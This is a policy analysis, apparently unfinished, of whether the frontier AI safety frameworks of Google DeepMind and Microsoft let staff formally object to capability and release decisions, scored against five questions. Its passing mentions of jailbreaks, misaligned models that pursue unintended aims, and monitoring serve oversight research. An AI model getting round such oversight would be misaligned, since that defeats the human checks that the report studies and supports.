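# Staff objection provisions in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

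## What a staff objection provision is and how to look for one

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and deciding how to respond to the results. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, automating attacks on computer networks, or speeding up AI research beyond people's ability to oversee it. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon each publish such a framework. A staff objection provision is a written rule that lets an employee who disagrees with a decision under the framework have the disagreement recorded, passed to someone with more authority, answered or disclosed.

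Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, counts sixteen companies that promised at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 to write one, four that joined later, and twelve that had published one by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an audit of all twelve for the organisation SaferAI, notes that California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A promise to staff therefore carries more weight in a framework than as an informal custom.

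### From a test result to a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1, sets out the company's steps in order. Google identifies the relevant risk domains and defines at least one Critical Capability Level for each, a capability at which a model without safeguards could bring a heightened risk of severe harm. For some domains it has added a lower Tracked Capability Level, meant for harm that is significant but not severe. Evaluators test how close a new model comes to these levels before its first release outside the company. They aim to give the model suitable tools and computing time, so that the scores reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. The company then makes a capability determination, which is its conclusion about whether the model has reached a level, based on the scores, expert opinion and other evidence.

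If the answer is no, Google deems the model an acceptable risk for further development and release. If the answer is yes, staff build safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a Critical level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. The model goes to outside users only after what Google calls "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. That acceptance is the deployment decision. The decision-maker is whoever the framework names as making either decision, but Google's phrase doesn't identify anyone.

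The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same pattern across its members' frameworks. One threshold identifies abilities that could enable extreme harm, and a later one is used to decide whether a model with those abilities is safe enough to release once safeguards are in place. The Forum listed six members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but not xAI.

A "yes" means that more people review the model and more paperwork is required, while a "no" lets it skip the assessment of remaining risk, the safety case and the governance function's approval. An employee who thinks a "no" is wrong is therefore arguing that the model should go through those later checks.

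### Why the judgement is partly subjective

Google acknowledges in a note to version 3.1 of its framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. For example, a model reaches Google's biological threshold, "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google measures this in what it calls reference scenarios, so someone has to decide whether those scenarios are realistic, how much help counts, and how much added harm is severe.

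Evaluators can also disagree about a low test score, which may mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the ability. One evaluator might think, for example, that another week of work on prompts and tools would have doubled the score. METR warns that evaluations may significantly underestimate a model's abilities without a dedicated effort to draw them out, and it quotes OpenAI's statement that the company treats any one-time test as a lower bound.

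In older industries such as nuclear power, engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of components. The Frontier Model Forum says risk estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and where developers do use numbers, these often come from consulting experts and have no historical record to support them. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

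A numerical threshold would reduce the room for disagreement but not eliminate it. In an early draft of its framework, which METR quoted in an older edition of its survey, xAI proposed limits on benchmark scores, with 15% on a virology test as an illustration. If a model scored 12%, an evaluator could still argue that it was capable of 20% and the testers had failed to bring that out, or that the test misses the skills that matter. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI dropped the specific capability thresholds from the final version.

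The deployment decision leaves even more room for disagreement. Google lists considerations such as how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, how often people have misused similar models, and whether rival models already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. It also refers to "balancing safety with innovation". An employee could accept every test result and still think the company has struck that balance badly.

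Relying on judgement to decide whether a threshold has been crossed doesn't discredit the frameworks, but it is why they need a rule for objections. A company can follow every rule and still judge wrongly. If a threshold were a reading on a gauge, a channel for reporting broken rules would be enough, because an employee could report a misreading.

### Disagreement, noncompliance and whistleblowing

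An employee who disagrees with a judgement thinks the company followed its rules but reached the wrong answer. A noncompliance report is a claim that the company broke its framework, for example by skipping a test or releasing a model without the required approval. A whistleblower disclosure is a report of lawbreaking or serious danger, made inside or outside the company, and the law protects the person who makes it from retaliation. Companies tend to describe all three as "raising concerns", so a reader can easily think a company has promised more than it has.

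Anthropic's framework, in the version 2.2 that METR quotes, shows how a noncompliance channel can leave disagreement out. Anthropic undertook to keep a process by which staff could anonymously notify its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, of potential noncompliance "with this policy". Suppose an evaluator there believed that a model had crossed a biological threshold. The tests ran on schedule, the report went to the chief executive and the officer, and the two of them decided that the model was below the line. The evaluator has no noncompliance to report. A conscientious officer might read the message anyway, but the wording doesn't oblige anyone to treat it as a valid report. (Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2.)

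Whistleblower channels leave out disagreement for a different reason, which is the level of danger they require. California's SB 53, for instance, protects employees with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who disputes a determination may believe only that the tests can't rule out the danger and that the model should get the stronger safeguards. A lawyer might argue that crossing a biological threshold without added safeguards meets the standard, but the evaluator would have to speak up without knowing whether that argument would succeed.

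Employees who file a noncompliance report or a whistleblower disclosure also allege that colleagues broke a rule or put the public in danger, while those who object to a judgement need only say that the evidence points the other way. If the only open channels require an allegation, an employee with an honest technical disagreement has to overstate it or take the easier option of keeping quiet.

Existing ratings mostly measure the neighbouring channels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), part of that non-profit's grading of AI companies, includes an item on explicit protection for staff who report violations of safety frameworks. A company could earn full marks on that item without giving an evaluator any way to object to a determination they think is mistaken. Stelling and colleagues come closer by rating "challenge functions", meaning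 people or bodies that can push back on management. They scored seven of the twelve companies at 10% or below. Their separate criterion for a "speak-up culture" covers anonymity and retaliation, which matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to object but don't determine what happens to the objection.

### The five questions

A framework contains a staff objection provision to the extent that its text answers these:

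1. May staff object to the judgement itself, meaning the capability determination or the deployment decision?
2. Does the company record the objection?
3. Does the objection reach someone other than the decision-maker?
4. Must someone answer it before release?
5. Does the company disclose the objection's existence to its board, a regulator or the public?

The question about the judgement comes first because the others depend on it. Even a thorough promise to log noncompliance reports doesn't commit a company to recording disagreements.

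A record matters because we can only tell later whether an objection to a forecast was right. If the model turns out to be as dangerous as an evaluator warned, a board or an investigator will want to know who gave the warning and what evidence they had.

The recipient of an objection matters because it may be the person whose decision is in dispute. Anthropic's old arrangement had this weakness. The officer who received noncompliance reports was also responsible, according to Stelling and colleagues, for approving relevant deployment decisions. The usual remedy is escalation, which means passing the matter to someone with more authority than the first recipient. If the decision-maker is already the most senior person in the company, the objection has to go to a board or an outside body.

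A staff objection provision requires the company to answer objections, which makes it a decision procedure rather than a suggestion box. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design for a hypothetical government-run programme to build human-level AI, proposes a dissent channel that resolves disagreements as well as receiving them. A surrogate would argue the dissenter's case to preserve anonymity, and whistleblower protection would be an addition to the channel. The US nuclear regulator and NASA both run formal dissent procedures. Companies will find it expensive to answer objections before release, but answering afterwards can't make up for failing to do so, especially when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that constitute it), because nobody can recall them.

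A developer can disclose a staff objection without identifying the employee or revealing technical details. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to periodically release information on internal reports of potential noncompliance, so at least one developer has considered similar disclosure workable for a related kind of complaint.

Each question gets one of three scores. "Yes" means that the company firmly commits, in the text in force, to what the question asks, and that the commitment covers disagreement with a judgement made within the rules. "Partly" means that the text meets only some of this. For example, the channel may be open to "concerns" in general without mentioning determinations, the promise may be hedged with "may" or "where appropriate", or the rule may cover the deployment decision but not the capability determination. "Silent" means that the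 text has nothing on the point. Stelling and colleagues also score firm commitments above discretionary ones, but on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. Three steps are enough for five narrow questions and a few sentences of text, and they leave fewer borderline cases.

This report uses "silent" instead of "no" because a company may have a good internal procedure that it has never published. The scores cover only what a company has publicly promised, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the company keeps its promise. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

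OpenAI is not one of the five companies, but its framework is a useful test case. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about potential violations of the policy "or about its implementation". An objection to a determination might count as a concern about implementation, so the framework scores "partly" on the judgement question. It also scores "partly" on the record, because OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating reports of noncompliance. The recipient question can't be scored without reading the separate Raising Concerns Policy, to which OpenAI refers the reader. OpenAI promises corrective action when it substantiates a report, but the quoted passages include no commitment to answer before release. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for a deployment decision, but the passages don't mention disclosing objections to it.

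### How to read a framework for the provision

The first step is to find the version in force, which can be hard to identify. Google DeepMind keeps a dated list on its website, with version 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Other companies revise more often. The index in METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.3 in May, and later to 3.4. As of October 2026, the most recent texts for the other four companies appear to be Meta's version 2 of April 2026, xAI's of 30 June 2026, Microsoft's of February 2026 and Amazon's of February 2025. Four of the five frameworks are therefore newer than METR's December 2025 survey, which is still useful for quotations but is not a safe basis for a score. For example, METR quoted Google's version 3.0, but Google added the description of its internal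 governance in 3.1. Drafts can also mislead, as with the xAI thresholds that later disappeared.

The next place to look is the governance section, first for the decision-maker, because the question of who receives an objection makes no sense without one. It may not be possible to identify one, since Stelling and colleagues found it unclear across the frameworks who holds the final decision or a veto. The footnotes are worth reading after that. Google's governance section is a single paragraph, but a footnote in its framework lets the unnamed governance function approve a low-risk outside release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a critical capability assessment. An employee might well want to contest that decision, and anyone who read only the governance section would miss it.

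The next step is to search the whole text for "concern", "escalate", "report", "retaliation", "dissent" and "disagree". Shortened forms such as "escalat" and "retaliat" work better, since companies favour nouns like "escalation". "Dissent" and "disagree" are the words most likely to lead to a real provision. "Report" will produce dozens of hits, nearly all about documents.

References to other policies are worth following because companies often keep the relevant rule in another document, or say they do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes a survey answer that Google's code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing. Other documents can also identify who makes the decision. Google (2026), an update on the company's responsible-AI work, names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, which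 the framework doesn't mention. The framework and the other document should be scored separately. A general code of conduct sets out where employees can report misconduct, and it gets credit here only if its wording covers a disputed determination.

The last step is to record the framework's version number, its publication date and the date it was read. If frameworks change as often as Anthropic's has, a score without a date becomes useless within months.

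### Passages that look like a provision

Most mistakes in looking for a staff objection provision come from the word "escalation", which usually refers to test results. Amazon's framework, as quoted by METR, requires the team that runs its dangerous-capability tests to report to senior leadership any evaluation that exceeds a threshold. This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't cover a team member who disagrees with the team's official finding that no threshold was exceeded.

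The next most common use of "escalation" is for incidents. Amazon also describes "incident escalation and response pathways" for remedying safety incidents with models already in use, such as jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues use the word in the same sense when they grade companies on "escalation procedures", giving credit for incident response plans. A high mark from them on that criterion is therefore not evidence of an objection rule.

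Google uses the term "escalation" twice in ways that could mislead. Its safeguards against misaligned models (systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) include "monitoring and escalation", which concerns the model's behaviour. Its governance paragraph mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but doesn't state who may escalate what, or to whom. This second phrase doesn't qualify for a "partly" because it mentions neither staff nor disagreement, though a generous reader might take it to cover an evaluator who dissents.

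Searches also turn up passages about customer complaints and user feedback. Google, for example, describes asking users, not its own employees, for feedback as part of its monitoring after launch.

Some passages come closer to a staff objection provision but fall short of one. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic undertook to solicit feedback from internal teams on each capability report, partly to identify weaknesses before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. This gives staff a chance to disagree, but only when the company asks, and nobody has to record or answer their feedback. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of its safety advisers' recommendation, which helps them find grounds for an objection but gives them no way to raise it. Anthropic also promised not to bind departing staff to silence, which protects people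 who speak in public but gives them no hearing inside the company.

### The test case

The same hypothetical case applies to every company. A developer is about to release a new frontier model outside the company for the first time. An evaluator employed on its biological testing team concludes that the model has crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. The official capability determination is that it has not. The evaluator and the decision-maker have seen the same results, but they disagree about whether the testers drew out everything the model could do and how much its help would matter to a person with modest training.

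An evaluator may disagree with a determination even when everyone has followed the framework. In this example, the team ran every required test, the results reached the right people on time, and the right person decided. Nobody hid or altered a result. As far as the evaluator knows, nobody has broken a law, and the evaluator doesn't claim that an attack is coming. The evaluator wants the disagreement recorded, shown to someone who didn't make the determination, and answered before the company's fixed release date.

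The biological threshold suits the purpose because all five companies had one in some form when METR compared their frameworks. Google's is the "uplift level 1" already described. In the text METR quoted, Microsoft rated a model "high" if it gave meaningful help with a known threat to someone of medium skill, such as a person with a science or engineering education. Meta's threshold described small groups with low or moderate skills succeeding at complex biological work. Microsoft and Meta have since issued new versions, so an auditor should take the threshold from the current text.

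Under a framework built like Google's, an official decision that a model is below the threshold also closes the other routes by which an evaluator's doubt might have reached someone senior. Nobody writes a safety case for a model below the threshold, and Google's aim of sharing information with government authorities applies only if the company itself assesses that a model has reached a Critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. If the decision-maker compromised and conceded that the model had reached the lower Tracked level, Google would assess the remaining risk without a safety case, and the evaluator would still think the company had picked the wrong level.

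## Google DeepMind: its safety councils and what its framework says about them

Google DeepMind is the division of Google that builds the Gemini models. Google has publicly mentioned five internal bodies that review or advise on its most powerful AI. It named three of them in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 but removed the names that September. In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, Google identifies no person or committee that an employee could take a disagreement to. That version was probably still in force in the autumn, when Rijo (2026) reported its lower thresholds and tighter security standard to the advertising trade in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

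### Who decides under version 3.1

Google divides its process into five stages. The second produces the capability determination, and the fifth is the deployment decision.

Google describes the capability determination only as something "we" do. The company involves internal and external experts "as needed", but it doesn't explain whether the evaluators, a manager or a committee draws the conclusion.

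It also doesn't explain what happens when Google can't tell whether a model has reached a level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that, according to Google's summary of its safety assessment, the company can't rule out that Argon, its newest frontier model, has reached various thresholds. A cautious company would assume that it has. But version 3.1 has rules only for models that have reached a level and models that haven't, so somebody has to choose which rules apply, and an evaluator could reasonably object to the choice.

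Google compares each new version of a model with the last one that went through a full assessment. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To find out, staff look at things like the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes run a lighter set of the dangerous-capability tests.

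Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the Critical levels, meant to catch a model that might cross a Critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical level and writes a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but it may instead move the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable. That is sensible when the threshold was badly placed, but an evaluator who thinks it was right would want to contest the change. Google doesn't name anyone who has to approve the plan.

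For deployment decisions, Google's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function". The phrase appears five times in version 3.1, but Google doesn't define it, even in the glossary it added to that version, so the function could be a committee, a legal department or a single executive. It accepts the remaining risk before an outside release and reviews any material update to the safety case afterwards. For the thresholds on AI research and misalignment, it must also approve high-risk uses inside Google, such as having the model automate AI research.

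Google commits more firmly to checking its own conduct. At least once a year it will review whether the framework is still appropriate and whether the company has adhered to it, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will look at the result. The evidence it lists for this review includes the record of adherence, outside research and evaluation results, but not objections from staff. Reviewers might therefore notice a skipped test, but they would notice a mistaken judgement only if later evidence exposed it.

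### The governance paragraph

Section 4.1, which Google added in version 3.1, is three sentences long. Google writes that it has a comprehensive internal governance structure, which includes legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, and that responsibilities for assessing and mitigating risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The framework doesn't assign any of these responsibilities to a named person or body, so if Google has clearly defined them, it has done so in another document.

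Google's wording doesn't make clear whether an evaluator can use the escalation procedures. It could describe a junior lawyer passing a hard question to a senior one, a safety reviewer taking a concern to a vice-president, or a product team trying to overturn a safety reviewer's refusal to approve a model's release.

A member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, made much the same criticism in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version. The reviewer complained that the section leaves out how Google divides up decisions, how matters get escalated, whether anyone can stop a release, and how the company settles disputes between its own teams. The last of these is close to what a staff objection provision would cover. The reviewer still called the update a meaningful improvement overall, mainly because of the Tracked levels and the stronger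 security standard. They also welcomed Google's decision to keep a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate one to meet legal obligations.

The review doesn't include a reply from Google, and Google's announcement of version 3.1 doesn't answer the criticism. The announcement consists of two short paragraphs added to the post about the previous version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The paragraphs cover the Tracked levels and the fuller account of risk management but don't mention the governance section.

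### How the council names came and went

The wording on who decides has changed with almost every version.

| Version | Who approves the response plan after an early warning | Who approves release of a model past a Critical level | Councils named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Nobody named | Nobody named | None |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, Trust & Compliance Council |
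| 3.0 (September 2025) | Nobody named | "The appropriate governance function" | None |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Nobody named | "The appropriate governance function" | None |

In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote only that it was exploring internal policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met an evaluation threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) went furthest in the second version, giving the three councils as examples of the bodies that would review and approve response plans and assigning the AGI Safety Council to review periodically how the company was implementing the framework. Because the list of councils began with "such as" and joined the names with "and/or", Google could have sent a plan to one council, to all three or to some other body and still have met this commitment.

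Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) drops both the councils' names and the governance section. Flynn and colleagues didn't mention the removal when they announced that version, and the change log in version 3.1 gives only a date for 3.0. Google may have had an innocent reason, since committees merge and change their names, and a company that can be fined for breaching its framework has an incentive to leave out details it may want to change.

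Besides removing the names, Google changed which models need approval. Under version 2.0, a governance body had to approve the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold, which could be before anyone had decided whether the model had reached the Critical level. Senior people would therefore have seen borderline models, including some that Google later cleared. Since version 3.0, Google has required a governance function's approval only for models that have reached a level, apart from the exception for low-risk releases without a full assessment. Version 3.0 is stricter about the safety case, which needed approval only before general release under version 2.0. It extended this requirement to all outside releases and, for models that could accelerate AI research, to large-scale internal use.

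Google also stopped mentioning pauses in its response plans. In version 1.0 it wrote that if safeguards weren't ready when a model reached the evaluation thresholds, it would put further deployment or development on hold or add other protocols. In version 2.0 it wrote that a response plan "may" involve a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold on development, although the governance function can still refuse a release. An evaluator who wanted more time before a model went further could have cited the earlier text.

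### What Google has published about each body

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the oldest of the councils whose history Google gives. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes it as a longstanding internal review group, and in March 2026 listed its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The council evaluates DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, a general statement of how the company means to develop AI, and advises research and product teams. Checking a project against broad principles differs from deciding whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, so it isn't clear that a dispute over such a decision would fall within the council's remit.

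The AGI Safety Council is a better fit for such a dispute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the council, which focuses on extreme risks from powerful future systems. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a post Legg co-wrote, the council analyses those risks and recommends safety measures. Two months earlier, version 2.0 had listed it among the bodies that could approve a response plan. An employee can't tell from these descriptions whether the council could stop a release.

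Google named the Trust & Compliance Council in version 2.0 without saying what it does. Its name suggests that it covers all of Google, while the other two councils belong to DeepMind. Neither DeepMind's responsibility page nor the account of governance forums in Google's February 2026 progress report mentions it.

That progress report describes the remaining two bodies. One is Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which Google says "approves model releases". It is the only one of the five that Google publicly says can approve a release, so it is the most likely candidate for the "appropriate governance function". But the framework doesn't connect the two, and the forum could equally be a later step that relies on some other group's acceptance of the risk.

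The AGI Futures Council is the most senior of the councils. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and it makes recommendations to both groups on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include technical safety and security, as well as sharing the benefits of AI widely and supporting ambitious scientific projects. An objection that reached this council would reach board members, but the council advises on long-term questions, so it probably wouldn't settle a dispute about one model's test results in the week before a launch.

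In these descriptions Google doesn't give a full membership list, voting rules or minutes for any of the five bodies, or say that staff have a right to be heard by them. The only individuals it identifies are the leaders of the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council. Keeping minutes private is reasonable because they could reveal unreleased products or security weaknesses, but a rule that any evaluator may put an item on the agenda would reveal neither.

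The council leaders also helped write the framework. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, credits King as one of the leaders of the work and Ibrahim and Legg with substantial contributions. Their involvement is unsurprising, but it means that an evaluator who thinks Google has set or applied a threshold badly might be objecting to the work of the person who hears the objection.

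### Reporting lines and the code of conduct

Without a formal route, an employee's disagreement goes up through managers, and Google changed that management chain in the summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of the division to chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, would run the division and report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

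A second change affects safety evaluators more directly. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google planned to move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and that global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. Some of the team worried that the move would harm their work, and DIGITIMES also reports internal concern about their independence.

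The effect on an objection could go either way. An evaluator in global affairs no longer works for the executives who build the model, which in principle makes it easier to tell them they are wrong. But the evaluator's own managers now sit in a division whose job is to represent the company to governments, and the forum that approves releases is in the division the evaluator has left. The *Journal* learned of the worries from an internal email and message-board discussions. That is thin evidence about how many people shared them, though it does show that at least some staff were discussing their doubts informally. (The employees who resigned over Google's April agreement with the Pentagon were objecting to a use of the technology rather than to a capability determination.)

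In version 3.1 of its framework, Google doesn't mention its code of conduct or tell employees where to take a concern, whereas OpenAI's framework at least directs them to a policy on raising concerns. The code's score is undecided and depends on whether its wording covers an honest dispute about evidence or only suspected misconduct.

### The score

Version 3.1 is silent on all five questions.

| Question | Score | The nearest thing in version 3.1 |
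|---|---|---|
| May staff object to the judgement? | Silent | Reviews with "escalation procedures", without mention of staff or disagreement |
| Does the company record the objection? | Silent | A yearly review of whether Google has adhered to the framework |
| Does it reach someone other than the decision-maker? | Silent | An unnamed governance function |
| Must someone answer it before release? | Silent | Acceptance of the remaining risk, for models that have reached a level |
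| Does the company disclose it? | Silent | An aim to share model details, test results and safeguard plans with authorities in some cases |

If an auditor answered "partly" to the third question because of the escalation procedures alone, any company with a management hierarchy would have to get the same answer.

Version 2.0 would also have scored "silent" on every question, since Google named the councils as approvers of plans but didn't invite staff to approach them. The older text was still more useful to a dissenter because it named the groups likely to be involved.

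### The test case at Google

The evaluator's model is new, so it goes through the full assessment, and the evaluator's scores are part of the evidence. If the official finding is that the model has reached no level, the governance function has no remaining risk to accept.

Suppose the scores did pass the alert threshold. Google would write a response plan, and the evaluator could argue for stronger safeguards while colleagues drafted it. Under version 2.0, a governance body would have had to approve the plan, so people with authority would have considered how close the model was to the critical capability level, even if none of them had heard from the evaluator. Under version 3.1, the plan can be to raise the alert threshold, and no governance body has to approve it.

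The evaluator could still write to the Launch Review forum, which presumably considers the model whatever the determination was, since Google describes it as reviewing model launches. They could also email Shane Legg, whose role is public. Either might work well, because forum members who care about safety would want to know that a biological tester thinks the official finding is wrong, and in many companies a direct message gets a faster answer than a form. But Google hasn't promised that anyone will record the message or reply before the release date, and a new employee who doesn't know who sits on the forum is worse off than a well-connected one.

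Outside testers may offer the best chance of a second opinion. For Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. It also published a report on how it tested the model and why it considered release safe. If an outside biology tester reached the evaluator's conclusion, Google would have to deal with it as an external finding. That would depend on the tester examining the same ability and pushing the model as hard as the evaluator thinks necessary. Version 3.1 doesn't require Google to mention internal disagreement in any published report, so a reader could see the official reasoning without learning that a member of the testing team had rejected it.

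A wrong determination could also affect later releases. Google would compare the next version with the one it had already cleared. If the cleared version already had the biological ability, the new one might show no material increase, and Google could decide that it didn't need another full assessment. The evaluator's best remaining chance of correcting the error would be evidence from the model's use, which Google monitors after launch.

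## Microsoft and Meta: frameworks that include a channel for staff concerns

Microsoft and Meta tell employees in their frameworks where to take a concern, but Google doesn't. Microsoft invites concerns about its framework and how the company applies it, so an evaluator could try to use the channel for a disagreement. Meta is building a channel for reports of broken rules and serious danger, and it plans to send those reports to the two officials who decide how dangerous a model is.

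### How Microsoft approves a release

The February 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* begins with a screening test. Staff run the company's most advanced models through benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, several times during training and again before deployment. If a model shows frontier abilities, they carry out a "deeper capability assessment" and score the model low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. Microsoft can deploy a model with ordinary safeguards if it scores low or medium. If it scores high or critical, staff add stronger safeguards and test it again until the score falls to medium or low. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce.

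Microsoft doesn't say who assigns the score, which is the capability determination. It hasn't yet set any levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so an evaluator worried about either would have no official score to dispute.

Microsoft is clearer about the deployment decision. The "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance program, or their delegates, approve or reject each recommendation to deploy. They receive the recommendation with the assessment documents, and it must make the case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy release. Microsoft doesn't limit who a delegate may be, so an employee can't tell how senior the final decision-maker is, or how independent of the people who built the model.

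The officers must also assess whether staff prepared the recommendation in "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". This gives a dissenting evaluator a chance to be heard, because an officer can't easily judge a testing team's good faith without hearing from a member who thinks the tests fell short. But Microsoft doesn't require the officers to ask for dissenting views, and the documents they receive include an argument for release.

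It's also unclear whether the officers see every frontier model. Microsoft says the documents they receive cover the assessments before and after safeguards, which suggests that they always receive a recommendation. But an appendix allows deployment of any model with a low or medium score under the company's general Responsible AI Program, and such a model doesn't need a second assessment. If only high and critical models go to the officers, a model may get no executive review under this framework even if an evaluator thinks its "medium" score is wrong.

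### The reporting paragraph

Microsoft encourages all its employees to use its existing internal channels to report "concerns relating to this framework and its implementation", as well as concerns about the company's AI governance more broadly. Employees may report anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect those who raise concerns from retaliation. It says its annual business conduct course, Trust Code, reinforces the importance of speaking up.

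In the first edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), employees "have the ability to report concerns" about the same subjects, with the same protections. The new edition's encouragement to report is an improvement, especially for a junior employee who wonders whether a report would be welcome, but it doesn't give a dissenter any new right. Neither edition specifies who reads a concern, whether anyone keeps a record of it, or when the employee will get a reply.

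The 2026 edition also mentions channels through which employees, customers and outsiders can report concerns about model performance, vulnerabilities and incidents. These channels are part of Microsoft's monitoring of models already in use. When a concern warrants an incident response, specialists assemble a team, find the root cause, fix the problem and typically hold a review afterwards, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), an account of its risk management for an international reporting scheme. This process suits a failure that has already happened, but an evaluator who predicts that an unreleased model will help an amateur build a weapon has no incident to report.

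### The Integrity Portal and Trusted Technology Review

The main internal channel is the Microsoft Integrity Portal, where staff report concerns about workplace behaviour, law and ethics, and digital and physical security. In November 2025 the company added a section called Trusted Technology Review, after months of employee protest over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud services. Brad Smith, the company's president, announced the section in a memo that the technology news site GeekWire published.

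Smith said that staff would have more ways to raise concerns about how the company develops and deploys its technology. He described the new section more narrowly, as a place to submit information about "practices that you believe may violate the company's policies" on developing and deploying technology. Staff may use it anonymously, the standard non-retaliation policy applies, and Smith promised that the company would follow up on what they send.

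Trusted Technology Review is therefore a form for reporting noncompliance. If a team released a high-risk model without the Executive Officers' approval, an employee could report it there. To use the form, an evaluator who thinks a "medium" score should have been "high" would have to claim that the score itself violated a policy.

Microsoft's general compliance page sets much the same limit. It asks staff to report concerns about compliance with the company's Standards of Business Conduct, its policies or the law, and it forbids retaliation against anyone who in good faith raises "a concern about potential misconduct", but a disputed biology score isn't misconduct. The framework, however, protects employees "who raise concerns", without mentioning misconduct. A dissenting evaluator would do better to cite the framework, although Microsoft doesn't explain which text prevails if a manager relies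 on the narrower one.

### Whether a "concern" can be a disagreement

The ordinary meaning of the words supports a broad reading. Implementing a safety framework largely consists of applying its thresholds to models, so an employee who thinks a score is wrong has a concern about implementation. Microsoft did not limit the channel to "violations" in 2025 or in the revision that followed the launch of Trusted Technology Review. It also invites concerns about AI governance "more broadly", which suggests that it wants to hear about more than broken rules.

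The case against is that Microsoft sends concerns to existing channels, which it describes elsewhere as a means of detecting compliance problems. An investigator there would probably check whether somebody broke a rule and close the case if nobody had. The reference to a course on business conduct also suggests that the drafters were thinking of wrongdoing. "Implementation" might cover only whether staff carried out the required steps, and not whether they reached the right conclusion.

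The broad reading more accurately describes what an employee may submit, so an evaluator could file the objection without misusing the channel. But the narrow reading is probably a better guide to what would happen to the objection, and the evaluator couldn't count on an answer from anyone with technical knowledge.

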